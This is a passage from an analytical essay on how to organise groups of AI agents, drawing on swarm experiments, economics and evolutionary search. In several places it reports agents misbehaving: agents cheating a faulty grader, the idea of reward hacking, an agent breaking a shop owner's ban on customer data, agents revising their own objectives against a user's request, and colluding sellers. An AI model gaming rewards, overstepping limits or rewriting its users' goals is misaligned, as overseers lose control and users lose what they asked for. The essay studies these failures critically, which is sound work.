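The judge may also have favoured the sequential protocol because its answers were longer. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges can prefer longer answers, and agents that build on one another's finished work may well produce them. No people graded the answers, and the tasks were synthetic, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The scores for agents with fixed roles, from another part of the study, are a further reason for doubt. The judge gave GPT-4.1-mini 0.971 and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6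 only 0.689. Dochkina suggests that strong models do worse when they can't organise themselves, but DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.978 under the same conditions.

Dochkina also concludes that only strong models benefit from autonomy. When eight agents chose their roles freely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher than with fixed roles and GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Yet GLM-5 is also one of the models that did better with the sequential protocol than with a coordinator, so a weaker model may need some structure but not a coordinator. Two models are too few to establish how strong a model must be to benefit from autonomy. The study also has only one author, so an independent replication would be valuable.

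The sequential protocol also takes longer as agents are added, because each agent waits for all the earlier ones. That may be fine for 16 agents writing a plan, but the protocol gives up the parallel work that makes large groups attractive.

### Swarms that search for security flaws

Anthropic tested much larger groups on work that agents can do in parallel. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one where to look.

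With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). However, roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within those directories.

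The swarm and the independent agents therefore differed in several ways. The swarm had a bigger budget, a forum and the freedom to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The independent agents had more central direction in one sense, because somebody had chosen a location for each of them. It is unclear how much of the swarm's success came from communication and how much from the freedom to choose where to search.

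Twelve flaws appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger swarm missed. A user who wants to find as many flaws as possible has good reason to run both. The choice of model also made a large difference, as a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

A group searching for flaws can tolerate individual failures unusually well, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work. When a group builds something together, one agent's failure can spoil the others' work.

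### Swarms that build a game

In another test, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build an open-world fantasy game that people could play as text in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours, a shared forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts with five models:

- The *baseline* told the agents to form teams and work together.
- The *prescribed roles* version told them which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing.
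- The *CEO* version named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. So comparing their quality can't reveal much about the best way to organise a swarm.

The CEO prompt is also a weak form of central direction. It gives an agent a title, but Anthropic does not describe giving that agent any power, such as control over which changes enter the shared code. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the program itself routed the work through the orchestrator. The fantasy games are therefore evidence against relying on a job title in a prompt, but weaker evidence about orchestrators that control the work.

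The model mattered far more to how the agents worked together. Anthropic counted how many *pull requests* (proposed changes to the shared code) the swarm accepted. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted.

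They did so mainly by staying out of one another's way, as a second measure shows. If agent $i$ wrote a share $p_{if}$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_f p_{if}\,(1 - p_{if})}{\sum_f p_{if}}.$$

Shared work is scored from 0, for an agent that works only on its own files, to close to 1, for an agent that makes small contributions to many files. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18. The typical agent on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview kept very high ownership of its files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had both a high rate of accepted changes and a fair amount of shared work.

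When agents keep to separate files, a high rate of accepted changes doesn't show that the parts fit together. Separating the files is still a reasonable way to avoid conflict, and a human manager might well assign the work that way.

### Fifty agents in Minecraft

Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a trial of a group without a leader. Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilization in the game. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its ambitious plans. The survivors became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

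An orchestrator could have settled that in one message, but it might equally have spent the time planning how to fertilise wheat. The researchers had no comparison group with a leader, and the agents had no way to measure their progress towards "thriving".

The same researchers had GPT agents play a strategy game, Mindustry, against agents on Claude Opus 5.5. They described the GPT agents as a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions fairly democratically. The hive won six of the seven games. Because the two sides ran on different models, the games can't show whether the hive won because of its organisation.

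### Matching the arrangement to the task

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether the agents completed the task, and few would have detected an agent breaking a limit like the shoe shop's ban on customer data. Shen and colleagues measured how well teams kept to ethical limits, but found little difference between flat and hierarchical teams. The table below is therefore a guide to getting work done, and the evidence is weakest for its last two rows.

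| Task or model | Arrangement the evidence favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible into separate parts | A team, with or without an orchestrator | Gains of 57 to 81% on financial analysis (Kim and colleagues) |
| Divisible, but nobody knows where to look | Agents that share findings and choose where to search | A 9.2% gain on web browsing (Kim and colleagues); 266 security flaws, though with a larger budget and search area (Anthropic) |
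| Sequential, with each step depending on the last | A single agent | Losses of 39 to 70% for every kind of team (Kim and colleagues) |
| Divisible and checkable by a program | Parts assigned in advance for a small team; tasks claimed from a list of failing tests for a larger one | Median speedups of 1.36 and 0.88 (*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*); the C compiler |
| Hard to check, such as the quality of a game | No arrangement of agents alone; a person has to give direction | Poor games under all three prompts (Anthropic) |
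| A model that already solves about half the tasks alone | Usually a single agent | The 45% rule, with exceptions (Kim and colleagues) |
| A strong model in a team | Self-chosen roles in a fixed order, with finished work visible to all | A 14% lead over a coordinator, as judged by a language model (Dochkina) |
| A weaker model in a team | Some fixed structure, such as set roles or a set order | One model that did 9.6% worse when it chose roles freely (Dochkina) |

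## What a fixed common objective costs in flexibility

In most experiments on central direction, the agents already shared a goal, and the researchers varied who gave the orders. Some researchers question the shared goal itself, arguing that an objective fixed in advance leaves out what individual agents know, gives every agent the same mistakes, can steer a search into a dead end, and goes out of date.

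### Knowledge that no planner has

The oldest of these arguments comes from economics. In the 1930s, economists debated whether a government could run an economy without markets. Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could set prices and correct them by trial and error whenever surpluses or shortages appeared. Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1945 essay, "The Use of Knowledge in Society", that planners lack the facts they would need. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises his view that knowledge is scattered across society in incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Much of it is local, hard to put into words and soon out of date. Prices let people act on it anyway. If leather becomes scarce, its price rises and shoemakers use less of it, even if they don't know why the price rose.

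Unlike a shoemaker, an agent can copy its entire history to another agent. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organisations through AI agents, points out that an agent can use another agent's memory as a data source. People usually need trust and shared experience to pass on knowledge they can't easily explain. Agents don't, but they still have to find the right agent to ask and judge whether what they extract is reliable.

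Copying also has limits. If 100 agents have each built up a history of 50,000 tokens, an orchestrator would have to read five million tokens to have the same information, and some of it would be stale by the time it finished. Copying also can't provide information that no agent has. The shoe shop's owner knew what she meant by "customer data", but no agent's history included it.

Still, Hayek's argument supports local decisions more than separate goals. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where computation happens. In an auction, for example, the bidders hold the information and the auctioneer works out who wins. A designer can similarly fix $G$ centrally and let each agent decide how to pursue it, as difference rewards do. Hayek's problem arises only when writing $G$ requires local knowledge. Suppose the conference's venue agent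 discovers that the cheapest hall has no lift. If nobody thought to include wheelchair access in the objective, the agent needs some way to raise the matter.

Experiments can easily miss this problem if they give the planner all the information at the start. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its simulated economy, where the planner could read the production data and capacities directly. A test of an orchestrator has the same weakness if the prompt contains all the facts.

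### The same error in every agent

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. Suppose ten agents answer customers' questions, and $G$ counts the questions they close. A careful answer takes ten minutes and solves the customer's problem. A stock reply takes one minute and solves the problem only one time in twenty, but still closes the question.

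| What one agent does for an hour | Questions closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Writes careful answers | 6 | 6 |
| Sends stock replies | 60 | 3 |

When all ten agents write careful answers, they close 60 questions an hour and solve 60 problems, so the count of closed questions exactly matches the number of problems solved. Once they try to maximise the count, they close 600 questions an hour but solve only 30 problems.

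The designer could deduct a point whenever a dissatisfied customer reopens a question. If a share $f$ of these customers do so, an hour of stock replies earns $60 - 57f$ points, compared with 6 for careful answers. Careful answers earn more only if about 95% of dissatisfied customers reopen their questions. With a two-point deduction, half is enough. The designer can repair the objective this way, but somebody has to notice the problem and know roughly how customers behave.

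Giving each agent its own objective spreads failures out but does not reduce the expected number of misdirected agents. If every objective has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, one agent in ten is misdirected on average, whether or not the agents share an objective. With a shared objective, there is a 10% chance that all ten agents go wrong together. With ten independent objectives, that almost never happens, but the chance that at least one agent goes wrong is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Separate objectives are therefore better suited to searching for security vulnerabilities, where one good agent can still succeed, than to building a compiler, where one bad agent can spoil the result.

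Marek Rosa, who founded the AI company GoodAI, suggests in a 2022 blog post, *What are the differences between centralized learning … and decentralized learning …?*, that separate objectives could prevent agents from gaming their rewards. His intuition, which he says still needs testing, is that an agent might hack its own reward but can't hack other agents' opinions of what its objective should be. In DeepMind's run with the faulty grader, 24 agents objected to the cheating, but this changed nothing because they had no power to act on their opinions.

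A shared objective is also easier to correct, since the designer has to change it only once. Goodhart's law is therefore a strong argument against an objective that nobody may revise, but a weaker one against a common objective.

### Searching without aiming at the goal

Even an accurate objective can be a poor guide to the next step. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this with simulated robots in a maze. Small neural networks steered the robots, and an evolutionary program repeatedly selected the highest-scoring networks and varied them.

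One version of the program scored each robot by how close to the exit it ended up. Another version, *novelty search*, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Here $x$ is where the robot stopped, and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest places where other robots had stopped. A robot in a crowded corner gets a low score, even if the exit is just behind the wall.

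| How the program scored robots | Easier maze: successful runs out of 40 | Easier maze: average robots tested | Harder maze: successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| At random | 21 | not comparable | 4 |

In the harder maze, dead ends led close to the exit, while the route out first led away from it. The program that aimed for the exit kept selecting robots that were stuck in the dead ends, so it did no better than chance. Novelty search soon had robots in all the dead ends, and after that only robots that went elsewhere could score highly.

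The maze's walls helped novelty search a great deal, however. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer ones, robots could wander off into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the program that aimed for the exit. Most tasks people give to agents resemble the open maze, because an agent could write endless reports that are new but useless.

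*OMNI* (2023) addresses this problem of relevance, noting that a learning agent can find countless learnable tasks that nobody would find interesting, such as slight variations on old ones. It uses a model trained on human writing to judge which tasks are interesting, and this worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The agent has more freedom to explore, but the model's judgement reintroduces a human standard.

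Novelty search also doesn't remove the goal from selection entirely, because the program still had to check whether each robot had reached the exit to determine when to stop. It needed about 35,000 robots on average to solve the harder maze. That many attempts are feasible in a simulation, but not for a real task such as booking a conference.

Every robot in a run was also scored by the same rule. The experiment is good evidence against using closeness to the final goal as the guide at every step, but it doesn't show that agents do better with goals of their own. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. They suggest using it to find rough solutions and then refining them with an objective.

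### Agents that revise their own objectives

An objective that was right at the start can become wrong when circumstances change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that agents should therefore adjust their own objectives in response to one another. "Machina sapiens" is their term for machines that learn and solve problems independently. Their examples are self-driving cars from different makers on the same roads, and batteries and chargers with different owners on the same power grid, where no designer can plan every encounter in advance.

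In their framework, agent $i$ starts with a goal $J_i$ and learns to subtract a penalty for behaviour that causes trouble for others:

$$J_i^{P} = J_i - \alpha H_i.$$

$H_i$ could measure how much of a shared resource the agent hoards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Such rules change with experience. For example, a car that merges aggressively detects other cars braking hard and learns to merge more gently. Agents also track how well others meet their expectations, and strengthen or weaken their ties to them based on this record.

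The user may then have no fixed standard for judging an agent. Suppose a driver tells her charger that she needs the car's battery at 80% by seven in the morning. Other chargers on the street respond badly whenever hers draws power at busy times, so it learns to give more weight to cooperation. By seven, the battery is at 50%. The charger has failed to do what the driver asked, though it may have done very well by its revised objective. The other chargers were protecting their own owners' interests, so their feedback is a poor substitute for hers. Li, Liu and colleagues recognise a related danger, that agents selling electricity might learn to collude.

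They also describe a "dilemma of self-reference". An agent revising its goal needs a standard for judging whether the new goal is an improvement, but the goal it is revising can't provide one. It also becomes unclear whether the designer, the user or the agent is responsible for any harm. They propose an "anchoring framework" to keep revisions within bounds, but don't specify what it would contain. In one special case, they do say that the rules should maximise $\sum_i J_i$. This is a system objective with equal weights, so it reintroduces a common $G$.

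The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. It argues persuasively that fixed rules will fail where many owners' agents meet, but that doesn't mean agents have to rewrite their users' goals. The driver could tell the charger that it must always reach a 60% charge and may bargain over the rest. The charger could then respond to its neighbours, and the driver could still tell whether it had done its job.

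### Whether freedom produces variety

Experiments with language models give good reason to doubt that agents will try different things if they are left free. People who want to leave them free often assume that they will. Rosa, for instance, expects groups with separate objectives to find diverse solutions, and a system with one objective to settle on a single answer.

In Anthropic's experiments, agents often made the same choice when they could have chosen almost anything. Eighteen of 30 agents chose the same branch name, and over half the agents in one swarm built ray tracers or self-hosting compilers. Several agents in different runs of a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

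This conformity can leave agents worse off. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. The agents could talk, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so agents that share all three will act alike. Removing the written objective doesn't remove the preferences that agents share from training. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and run on different companies' models.

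Using different models may add less variety than one would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended request from each of 25 models. If every model had its own style, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. On average, they came from about eight. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this kind of evidence shows. The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally resemble one another less. Some of the effect remained when Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues allowed for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the problem may be easier to reduce than the original paper claimed.

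The way a group works together also affects how varied its ideas are. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic for each type of group. They estimated the number of different ideas with the Vendi score, which is 1 for 50 copies of one proposal and 50 for 50 completely unrelated ones. Groups of agents playing junior researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were rated slightly better (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88).

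Removing the leader did not by itself make a group's proposals varied. When agents had neither roles nor a hierarchy, their proposals were nearly as similar to one another as those from groups led by a senior expert. The most varied groups also had no leader, but a designer had told each agent to act as a junior researcher. Adding agents didn't help much either. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. A designer who wants variety should probably create it deliberately, for example by giving agents different starting material and having them work alone before they talk.

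### How tightly to constrain a group

If complete freedom doesn't produce variety and a rigid objective can mislead, the best arrangement may lie somewhere in between. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, try to turn this idea into a design method. They sort failures into three kinds:

- *Too strong*: drones with very strict rules for avoiding obstacles all swerve together at a fallen tree and never finish covering the area.
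- *Too weak*: agents with no limits on shared resources block communication channels to keep information from others.
- *Misplaced*: each factory in a network maximises its own output, and deliveries across the whole network get slower.

These are illustrative stories rather than records of real events, as Li, Ren and Lu make clear. To go further, they represent the strength of the constraints by a number $\lambda$ and propose a simple model:

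$$\kappa = 1 - e^{-a\lambda}, \qquad \rho = 1 - e^{-b\lambda}, \qquad A = e^{-c\lambda}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the probability that the group stays within its target, $\rho$ is how similar its behaviour is from run to run, and $A$ is how well it adapts. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the system. The designer combines the three quantities into one score, $J = \kappa^{\theta}\rho^{\psi}A^{1-\theta-\psi}$, where the exponents reflect how much each quantity matters. A design counts as feasible if the weakest constraint that makes $\kappa$ high enough is no stronger than the one that maximises $J$.

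Suppose $a = b = 5$ and $c = 1$. With equal weights, $J$ is highest at $\lambda \approx 0.48$. A group that must stay within its target 90% of the time needs $\lambda \approx 0.46$, so the design is feasible. At 95%, it needs $\lambda \approx 0.60$, and the design fails. But if the designer lowers the weight on adaptability from a third to a tenth and splits the rest equally, $J$ is highest at $\lambda \approx 0.77$, and the design passes at 95%. The result therefore depends partly on the designer's priorities, and Li, Ren and Lu recommend reporting how much it changes with the weights.

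The model also doesn't fit their account very well. They expect light constraints to improve adaptability at first, but in the model $A$ falls from the start. A single number for a constraint's strength also can't show whether the constraint is misplaced. The factories need a different rule, not a stricter or looser version of the one they have.

Their pilot study used two simulated tasks and, as they stress, tested none of their hypotheses. Changing the constraints made almost no difference in one task and showed only faint signs of an effect in the other. So far, controlled emergence is a useful description with a plan for measurements. A designer could already use part of that plan by running a group many times under looser and tighter limits to see where its performance starts to suffer.

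### Fixing the goal and leaving the methods free

Several researchers arrive at a similar compromise, in which people set the goal and the limits, and agents decide who does what and how. Li, Ren and Lu would make certain values hard limits and let a human veto override everything else, while leaving the group room to organise itself. Lehman and Stanley suggest searching for novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum standard. In Dochkina's study, agents chose their own roles within a fixed order.

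This answers much of Hayek's argument, because agents can use what they know locally. It also leaves room for detours like the one the maze required. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a method. The programming language is a method to a user who just wants a working backend, but to the users in Anthropic's experiment it was the instruction itself. The agents that settled the language by a contest treated it as open. The shoe shop's analyst likewise treated the choice of data as a method, though the owner had meant it as a limit.

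The compromise also doesn't determine who may change a limit when it stops making sense. Suppose the conference hall floods a week before the event, and the only replacement would take the total to €43,000, which is €3,000 over budget. The agent then has to either cancel the conference or spend money the user never agreed to. It should ask her, but if the hall needs an answer within the hour and she is on a plane, it needs to know in advance whether she would rather risk losing the conference or going over budget.
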